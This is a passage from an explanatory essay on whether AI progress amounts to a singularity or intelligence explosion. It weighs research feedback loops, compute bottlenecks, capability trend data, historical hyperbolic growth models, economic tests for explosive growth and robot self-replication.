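All these estimates come from years when AI companies were rapidly buying more chips, whereas the formula assumes that research can speed up with a fixed supply of chips. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Epoch AI estimates that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and experiments used the rest. Even a million excellent automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

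Eth and Davidson take this obstacle seriously, along with the months it takes to train each new model. They reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more experiments each year and finish each training run sooner.

This reply works only if the cost of running experiments falls faster than the size of the experiments researchers need grows. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and experimental computing, to estimate how easily the companies can substitute researchers for computing. Their results were inconclusive. An AI company could run a better test by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of computing and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test: asking research managers how much more progress they would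 make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or twice as much of both.

The results for small and large models raise a further problem, which is that some software improvements may help only when a company has enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which ability equals training compute *T* multiplied by either *T* or software efficiency *A*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further has no effect unless the company buys more chips.

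However, researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because companies kept paying for bigger runs. If chips became scarce, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at the scale of a leading AI company. Until someone does, estimates of *r* from years when hardware was growing may be too high for a period when hardware is fixed.

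Software can have its own bottlenecks. AlphaEvolve sped up only one part of Gemini's training, so total training time fell only slightly. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if AI keeps improving only some parts of the process, the result may be a temporary "growth spurt" that ends once the other parts limit progress. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of new models.

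METR found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors to NanoGPT estimated that their own work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer models may do better, but it is evidence that automated researchers can quickly use up the easy ideas.

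In practice, hardware is unlikely to stay fixed. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment. That money buys more chips and data, which help to produce better AI. The world's AI computing capacity already grows about 3.3-fold a year. This economic loop adds to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if neither loop could accelerate it alone. The economic loop is slower than the software loop and easier to interrupt, because data centres need land, electricity and permission. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

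### How strong the feedback is now

AI has not fully automated AI research, so the fixed-hardware formula doesn't describe the present. Cunningham and colleagues have a broader test that also applies while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

- *r*, the returns to research
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable
- the percentage rise in AI's capability when software becomes 1 per cent more efficient

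If the product is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of human researchers and the chip supply stay the same. The paper's term for this is "self-sustaining acceleration". In the fixed-hardware formula, effort rises in step with software, so the last two quantities multiply to 1 and the test is whether *r* is greater than 1.

The test also avoids the problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. If researchers squared their measure of capability, the figure for capability would double and the figure for research effort would halve, leaving the product unchanged.

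The paper applies the test using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It calculates that if *r* is 1, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

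The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above it, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, or a little under three-fifths of the required strength. The researchers' estimate is thought very likely to be too high, so the true strength is probably lower.

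The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger. Using the same economic model, he concludes in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A lower estimate of the productivity gain brings the calculation close to his figure. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. If that were the whole gain over the 16 points, the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

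Naam also argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. If *r* is 1, research effort has to triple every year for software efficiency to keep tripling. Leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, which they cannot do for long. AI could therefore take over much of the research without speeding up progress, if it mainly does work that companies would otherwise have had to hire more people to do.

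This is consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, which found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI. A smaller speed-up is still possible, but the finding suggests that the large increases in code and automated work at Anthropic have not sped up research by an equally large amount.

Even so, weak feedback today is limited evidence about what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Thorstad's bottleneck example suggests why it could strengthen suddenly. While people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, making AI faster at the other nine-tenths helps less and less. If AI took over the last tenth, that limit would disappear, though a shortage of chips or good ideas could become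 the new one. The feedback could therefore look too weak for an explosion until shortly before one began.

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call their paper's estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam accepts that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In a METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median of 8 per cent.

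An acceleration could also be confined to fields such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all fields. But a system that worked only on improving its scores might discover how to learn a new skill from very few examples, which would help in almost every field.

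## What counts as a discontinuity

People who call a singularity a discontinuity may mean that a curve reaches infinity, that growth moves to a permanently higher rate, that one advance lands far above the trend, or that prediction stops working. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Compounding growth doesn't necessarily cause a discontinuity, since AI software could double in quality every year for decades while each year otherwise resembled the last.

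### Four kinds of break

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a singularity in mathematics is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. The equations for gravity also fail at the centre of a black hole, which *Is This the Singularity?* compares to dividing by zero. No real quantity becomes infinite, so researchers can only check whether growth has so far followed a curve that heads towards infinity, such as a hyperbola. Each doubling on a hyperbolic curve takes less time than the one before, by a fixed proportion, so growth has stopped being hyperbolic if the doublings stop getting shorter.

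A lasting change in growth rate is less dramatic. An economy that had grown by 3 per cent a year might start growing by 30 per cent a year and continue at that pace. Economists could compare the rates before and after, but would have to wait several years to rule out a temporary boom.

A jump is a single advance far above the trend, after which growth may return to its old pace. If the record for a race has fallen by a tenth of a second a year, and then one runner beats it by three seconds, she has made 30 years of progress in a day. Finding a jump requires measurements of the same quantity over a long period, because otherwise there is no trend to compare it with.

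Failure of prediction is the hardest to test, since someone has to specify whose predictions fail, about what, and how far ahead. Unpredictability alone doesn't make something a singularity, since nobody can reliably predict next year's share prices either. A fair test would put similar questions about technology to the same forecasters every year and score their answers. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. If good forecasters' scores on questions two years ahead rose towards 0.25, that would be some evidence of the "opaque wall" that Vinge described. Repeated underestimates of AI are weaker evidence, because a forecaster who is always too low can learn to guess higher.

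People often combine these meanings. *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) defines the singularity as a point where the rate of technological advance approaches infinity and nobody can predict what happens afterwards. But rapid growth and unpredictability don't always occur together. A curve can be easy to predict until just before it reaches infinity, and share prices are unpredictable without growing especially fast.

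### Why an exponential has no special point

Exponential growth fits none of the four meanings, however fast it is. Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on such a curve, the part ahead looks "impossibly steep" and the part behind looks "irrelevantly flat". He concluded that the feeling of being at a critical point is very bad evidence of being at one.

A quantity that doubles every year will be 1,024 times its present size in ten years, and ten years ago it was 1/1,024 of its present size. This is true in every year. In symbols, 2^(*t* + *s*) = 2^*s* × 2^*t*, so moving *s* years along the curve has the same effect as multiplying its height by a constant. A graph scaled to fit the current value therefore looks the same on any date. The bend where the curve seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the axis, and on a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line.

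Seth also thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, but that doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. If growth is exponential throughout, later historians won't find a special point on it either. Hindsight does help identify the other kinds of break, such as a change in the growth rate, which may be indistinguishable from noise in a few years of data.

A hyperbolic curve is different because its formula reaches infinity on one particular date. In the best-known example, that date is Friday 13 November 2026.

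### The doomsday formula

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in *Science*. They noted that crowding usually slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. But they suggested that a larger human population might improve its own living conditions and grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate.

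Let *N* be the number of people. In ordinary exponential growth, *N* rises by a fixed percentage each year. The authors instead let the percentage rise with *N*, which is the same kind of feedback that makes software growth hyperbolic when returns to research are high enough. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and got:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

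Here *t* is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is almost inversely proportional to the time left until 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by only about 7 per cent, although they covered nearly two thousand years and several technological revolutions.

The table compares the formula with the real population.

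| Year | Years left | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 46.9 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 6.9 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | 0 | Infinite | About 8.3 billion |

For decades the formula predicted population well, and if anything its predictions were too low. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* dates population's departure from the curve to around 2000.

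Sandberg's survey of singularity models dates population's departure from the formula to 1970. That is roughly right for the growth rate, which peaked in the late 1960s, but not for the number of people. Under the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the singularity. By 1980 this was 2.1 per cent, while real growth had fallen to about 1.8 per cent. By 2020 it was 14 per cent, while real growth was about 1 per cent. The departure was visible in the growth rate about 15 years before it was visible in the total population.

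The predicted doomsday date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, which covered the scatter of the data around the curve but not the chance that growth would stop following it. The date is also less certain than it appeared, because *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with a slightly different exponent and doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

The same source attributes the failure to the formula's lack of any limit on resources. But population growth slowed mainly because parents chose to have fewer children, including in countries that were getting richer, and not because people ran out of food. Von Foerster and his colleagues had themselves recommended bringing families down to just over two children, which is close to today's world average. A fitted singularity can therefore fail long before growth reaches a physical limit, because the people whose behaviour produces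 the curve change what they do.

People can easily make the same mistake with AI. According to the release dates Shivam cites, Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model and 73 days to the one after that. Each gap was about 40 per cent of the last. If that pattern had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and the company would have released infinitely many models within seven weeks. Instead, the gaps averaged roughly 60 days across 2026. The fit was good, but it had only three data points, and companies time releases partly for marketing reasons.

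### Growth modes, jumps and takeoffs

The economist Robin Hanson looks for changes in growth rate instead of a curve that reaches infinity. In 2000 he described the history of world output as a sequence of exponential "growth modes". Output doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth was thus about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 60 times faster under industry than under farming. Another change of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

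Two past changes are very little evidence for a third. The figures for early output are also rough guesses, and von Foerster's single smooth curve fits much of the same history without any separate modes. But in Hanson's model, people could overlook a break that had already begun. Suppose a new sector makes up a ten-thousandth of the world economy and doubles every month. After nine months it is still about 5 per cent as large as the rest of the economy, and total output looks almost normal. Five months later it is larger than the rest. Someone who measured that sector separately would have noticed its growth from the beginning.

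The research group AI Impacts has searched the history of technology for jumps. It extends the earlier trend to the date of an advance, then calculates how many years of progress at the old rate would close the gap between the trend and the advance. For exponential trends, it does this calculation on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, about ten events each represented more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the 1858 launch of the *Great Eastern*, a ship far larger than any before it, and the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than other explosives.

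This definition is clear but can mislead when earlier progress was slow. If a record had improved by a millimetre a century, an improvement of two millimetres would count as a jump of 200 years. The measure also works only if someone has tracked the quantity. In July 2026, according to Shivam, Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades. Nobody kept a yearly measure of the hardest problem that AI could solve, so there is no earlier trend to compare this result with, though it may look like a huge jump.

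In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by an average of 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would require faster growth in world output than any on record.

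Christiano's definition separates a fast takeoff from growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, two ideas that people tend to confuse. On a curve like von Foerster's, a quantity doubles between eight and four years before the final date, and its first one-year doubling starts two years before that date. If world output followed this curve, the takeoff would be slow because a four-year doubling would come first, even though the formula ends in infinity. In the example of the sector that doubles every month, output would double within a year with no earlier four-year doubling. That takeoff would be fast, even though each part of the economy had grown at a constant rate.

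The economic test could also miss a break confined to AI research. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories might take far longer to change daily life, because companies need time to reorganise their work around new technology and governments need time to develop expertise.

### What the AI trends show

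METR's time horizons are among the most widely cited measures of AI progress. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the model's chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore fails half the tasks that take skilled people 12 hours, so it isn't reliable on tasks of that length.

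Shivam reports that the horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or seven and a half doublings in 23 months. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019.

At the longer doubling time, a four-minute horizon would have reached only about 50 minutes by early 2026. By AI Impacts' method, the actual horizon was about two years ahead of that trend. This overstates the lead, because Claude 3 Opus was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4 had been a year earlier. Starting the projection from GPT-4 reduces the lead to about 15 months. Either way, the lead built up over many releases, so the evidence points to faster growth since 2024 rather than one large jump.

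METR's estimates don't show that the doubling time for the length of task models can complete is still getting shorter, as hyperbolic growth would require. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, but they aren't strictly comparable with METR's, because the institute used the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

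METR's time-horizon chart can no longer show whether a new model marks a discontinuity. In May 2026, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The set has too few longer tasks to show where a model begins to fail, so the chart could not distinguish a later model that had jumped to 200 hours from one that had stayed on trend.

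A time horizon could also become infinite for a system no better than a competent team of people. If the system could complete at least half the tasks of every length, perhaps by dividing long projects into short ones and checking each part, its horizon would have no upper limit. The infinite value would then be due more to how the horizon is defined than to the system's ability.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The best score was 142 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra).

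Extrapolating from GPT-5 at 15 points a year gives a score of about 166 for Astra's release date. Astra scored one point higher, a lead of about three weeks. With Epoch's later estimate of 14 points a year, the lead is a little under two months. The index therefore gives good evidence of a change in growth rate in 2024, but no evidence of a jump in 2026. The 2024 change was also small by Hanson's standards, since the rate of progress less than doubled.

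The index has no natural unit, so this steadiness depends partly on how Epoch built the scale. A different scale could turn the steady rise since 2024 into an accelerating one, but it could not easily create or hide a sharp bend, because smoothly stretching a graph leaves sharp bends in place.

A single benchmark is a poor guide to discontinuity because scores can jump even when models improve steadily. If most of the problems on it are of similar difficulty, a steadily improving model will fail nearly all of them for years, then solve most of them within a few months. The score will then stop rising, however much the model continues to improve. The best models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier to solving nearly all of it in 14 months, but steady improvement could have produced that jump.

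### Altman's gentle singularity

In "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, Sam Altman described something close to a steady rise at a higher rate. He declared that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is past the event horizon. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* reports his view that AI agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, and that he expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and useful robots perhaps a year later. He argued that expected profits pay for data centres, which make possible more powerful AI that brings in more money. AI also helps with research, he wrote, and may one day help build its own infrastructure through robots.

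Altman described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, Shivam notes, and said this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. He also anticipated Seth's point about exponentials, writing that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

Shivam thinks that Altman and his peers appear to use "singularity" differently from the people who coined it. Marcus calls Altman's essay self-contradictory and complains that it never defines the term. Fortune (2026) contrasts Altman with Kurzweil, and describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which technological progress is impossible to predict. In Altman's account, the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal.

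Fortune overstates the contrast, because Kurzweil also relies on a smooth curve and describes life after the singularity in some detail. Altman's usage has older precedents. In Ulam's report, von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach a singularity, without mentioning a sudden event.

Even so, the charge is largely right, because little discontinuity is left in the essay. An exponential curve has no jumps and never reaches infinity. Altman also can't consistently say that prediction has failed while giving a timetable for the next two years. His forecast for 2026 has held up fairly well, since AI systems did produce new mathematics that year, but that accuracy makes it harder to argue that he had already passed a point beyond which nobody could see. He could still claim that growth has moved to a lasting higher rate. The data since 2024 give that claim some support,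 but it is much weaker than what most people mean by a singularity.

### Crossing the horizon unawares

Altman's event horizon needn't conflict with his smooth curve. In a Business Insider interview quoted by The Week, Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole. At some point the traveller will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever from the rest of the universe, though everything will still seem the same.

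The physics is correct for a large enough black hole, because the forces that would pull a traveller apart are weaker at the horizon of a bigger hole. Someone who fell into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, which has the mass of about four million suns, could cross the horizon without feeling anything unusual. No instrument there could detect the crossing either, because the horizon is defined by whether light can ever escape, and that depends partly on what falls into the hole later. The traveller would reach the singularity itself within about a minute of crossing.

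The event horizon is therefore a point of no return, not the place where the equations fail. Axios reports that the people building frontier AI increasingly believe they have passed the event horizon, which amounts to a claim that the process is irreversible. Irreversibility does not require a jump or a change in growth rate, and either of those can occur in a process that is still reversible. For example, people could reverse a sudden advance if they were able to switch it off and do without it.

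Bostrom's comparison explains how humanity could pass the horizon without noticing, but it isn't evidence that this has happened. If life would seem normal either way, we can't conclude anything from a normal week. Bostrom claims much less than Altman, since he sees only the first stirrings of recursive self-improvement.

The comparison also assumes that something makes return impossible. Gravity does that for a black hole, but no known law does it for AI. Marcus argues that people can still shut the systems down and that they fail to do so mainly out of greed. A more serious worry is that companies and countries might be unable to stop because each fears the others will continue. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. Shivam reports that one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".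 That reluctance could have the same effect as a black hole's horizon, except that an enforceable agreement could remove it.

### Did the singularity happen in the nineteenth century?

A break that is easy to miss from inside may already be over. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and had finished by the end of 1918. (An event's past light cone contains everything that could already have affected it.) He finds the usual signs of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to foresee. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance and time. Daily life, social organisation and the natural environment changed profoundly, and people embraced the fusion of humanity with machines.

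Shalizi's candidates for the inhuman minds are markets and modern bureaucracies, which process information, communicate and control on an enormous scale, and draw more and more of the world into their operations. He says that they are not intelligent in the way people experience intelligence, but that they never stop calculating. This is an early version of the view he later shared with Farrell and others, that language models are cultural and social technologies. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* agrees with that later work and describes AI as the latest phase in a very old process, in which complex and partly self-regulating systems come between people.

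Industrialisation clearly meets one of the tests for a discontinuity, because on Hanson's figures growth became about 60 times faster and stayed faster. It also partly meets the test of failed prediction, because economists who lived through the early decades, such as Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, did not foresee the lasting rise in living standards. But output never approached infinity, and the change was too gradual to count as a jump. Industrialisation wasn't a singularity in Good's or Vinge's sense either, because markets coordinate people's work but can't do all the intellectual work of any one person.

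It is hard to say when the change ended. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who reproduces Shalizi's post, divides the change into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the pattern for later life. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, places the great improvements between about 1870 and 1970. He is replying to a writer who thinks the singularity has already arrived with iPhones and 3D scans of unborn children.

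DeBoer's main example is US infant mortality. In 1900, about 100 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. The rate fell to around 30 in 1950 and about 20 in 1970, and is now a little under 6. He calls the last 30 years the nearly flat end of a transformation that was essentially complete before the digital revolution.

He is right if we count lives. The fall between 1900 and 1970 saved 80 babies in every 1,000, and the fall since then has saved about 14. But the death rate fell by about 2.4 per cent a year between 1900 and 1950, 2 per cent between 1950 and 1970, and 2.3 per cent since. On a logarithmic scale that is nearly a straight line, with no sign that anything ended in 1970. Parents have good reason to care more about the number of deaths, but someone looking for a discontinuity has to choose a scale before looking at the graph.

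## How much of the world has to change

If AI systems at one company started building their own successors tomorrow, life outside the company would go on much as before, at least for a while. Hospitals would have the same staff, factories would run the same machines, and a three-year drug trial would still take three years. Good's intelligence explosion could happen inside a single laboratory, whereas the singularities of von Neumann, Vinge and Clark involve changes to human affairs, or at least science, as a whole.

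AI may already have sped up one laboratory without changing much outside it. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain benchmarks as a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). More computing power could not explain the difference, and METR credited AI's help with the research. The speedup is a big change for Anthropic, but the estimate does not measure any change on farms or in hospitals.

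One proposed measure of the wider change is the share of research that machines do. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August, but AI research employs so few people that most of the world's work would be untouched even if machines led all of it. Another proposed measure is the number of machine workers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that Clark asked his audience in Bangkok what it would mean to run "hundreds or thousands of copies of me". Such copies are easy to count, but their number is hard to convert into an equivalent number of human workers because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

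Economic growth is a broader measure because it covers everything people pay for, though it leaves out much of what they get for free. Physical production, such as the output of steel, electricity or robots, is harder to exaggerate but will probably be among the last things to change.

### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adds that the change must happen in a far shorter time. Because the definition concerns effects, a collection of narrow programs could be transformative, while an AGI that nobody used would not be. A society could also be transformed without reaching Bostrom's posthuman condition.

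Explosive growth is a more exact term. Researchers usually take it to mean that world output rises by about 30 per cent a year, or ten times the present rate. The economist William Nordhaus sets a lower bar. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, puts the singularity at the point where growth passes 20 per cent a year. Anthropic's economists have modelled slower growth than either. Their most extreme scenario for the United States has output growing by 15 per cent a year, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*

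Output after *n* years at a growth rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*n* times its starting level.

| Yearly growth | What the rate represents | Time to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | World economy now | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 15% | Anthropic's extreme scenario | 5 years | 4.0 times |
| 20% | Nordhaus's threshold | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | Explosive growth | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

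Growing at 3 per cent a year, the world economy would take 89 years to grow as much as it would in ten years at 30 per cent. Steady growth of 30 per cent a year is still exponential, not hyperbolic.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus divides the inputs to production into information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else, mainly labour. In his model, the future depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital.

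If the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is above 1, firms can produce with more and more computing and relatively little labour. Some of the output pays for more computers, the computers keep improving, and growth speeds up without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes the constraint, and better computers eventually make no difference.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the amount of labour is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more effective each year and the elasticity is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. Wages also rise extremely fast, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, because total income becomes enormous and workers still receive a small share of it.

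He derived six signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in American data. The table gives his results and what the Stanford lab reported on 1 July 2026 for the three signs it still tracks.

| Sign | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford lab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but decisive only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
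| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Dropped as ambiguous |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Yes, but decisive only after 100 years or more | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not yet tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. It rates six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence.

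The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound. For each indicator, the lab simulates the range of values it could have reached if its trend had stopped in 2010, and counts a value in the top 5 per cent of that range as strong evidence. An indicator can therefore earn a strong rating just by continuing an old trend. According to the lab's notes, this is what happened with both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' fixed assets, which were rising long before ChatGPT.

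The lab's reason for dropping the ratio of capital to output also weakens one of Nordhaus's negative results. If machines kept getting better at producing things, each unit of capital would yield more, so the ratio could fall even in the kind of economy he was looking for.

The tests are better at detecting a transformation that has reached the national accounts than at predicting one. Past data on how easily machines replace labour come from machines that could do few office jobs, and a machine that could do nearly all of them would change the results. Nordhaus got his date of 2100 by assuming that capital's share of income will keep rising at its recent rate.

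### The tasks that are hardest to automate

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what would happen if AI automated both production and research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that growth could in principle reach a singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would keep it within bounds. Charles Jones calls these sectors "weak links" in later papers.

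Suppose that automated and human tasks each account for half of the economy at first, and that the amount of human work never changes. Let *A* be the amount of automated work compared with the start, and σ the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of task. In a standard economic model, output compared with the start is:

*Y* = (½ · *A*^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *A*.

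| σ | Output with 100 times the automated work | Output with a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | Just under 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 17 times | 42,000 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never double, however much the machines do. People would have almost unlimited software and legal advice but no more nursing or plumbing than before.

Nordhaus found some evidence of this effect in 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of people's budgets, which slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, since its share of spending rose as its prices fell.

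The weak-link argument applies only while machines cannot do some tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth can become singular despite the bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), physical capital, such as factories and power stations, would become the new bottleneck if AI took over all mental work.

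### Robots that build robots

Physical capital would stop being a bottleneck if machines could make more of it. In 2025 Forethought called this an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build more robots and factories, which then build still more. If a full set of machines, including the mines, chip plants and power stations it depends on, can make a copy of itself in two years, the stock of machines can double every two years.

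*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, divides this transformation into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, which doesn't require any new kind of robot. In the second, machines reproduce without people, and in the third, manufacturers build things with atomic precision.

Davidson and MacAskill think the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in industry than in software. One reason to agree is that a second factory is usually no harder to build than the first, while a second discovery is often harder to make.

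A later estimate from Forethought uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If labour were free, the physical economy could double about once a year even under heavy regulation, more than three times the rate that counts as explosive. This is a very large assumption, because free labour requires robots that can do every physical job and cost almost nothing to run.

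Today's robots are far from that. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that pace continued, they would make about a million in 2028 and 16 million in 2030. Epoch AI assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would still be running production, so this growth would not be the start of an industrial explosion. It expects robots to speed up their own manufacture only after companies have put a large number of capable ones to work.

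For robot production to sustain itself, robots would have to assemble motors and gearboxes, wire new factories and repair one another after unexpected failures. The Figure robots at BMW loaded sheet metal, and the home robot NEO sometimes needs a remote operator for household chores. *Toward deep automation* argues against picturing humanoids simply replacing people on the factory floor, because machines can supply the eyes, brains and hands that people contribute to production without having a human shape. Counting humanoids could therefore miss much of the progress in automation.

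The Stanford lab measures how much of each dollar customers spend on a product goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, all the way down the supply chain. This measure doesn't depend on what the machines look like. At 100 per cent, machines would be making the product, the machines that make it, and so on. For electronics the figure is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet that machines are taking over their own production.

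### AI as normal technology

Even a very capable machine changes little until people use it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor start from this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also call electricity and the internet normal, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They use the word to object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, gives the example of training a new language model (invention), building a legal research tool on it (innovation) and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt it (diffusion). AI companies control the pace of the first stage but not of the last. Firms have to reorganise their work and train staff, and in risky fields such as medicine they also need evidence that the system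 is safe. At each point someone decides whether to go ahead, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of how they deploy AI.

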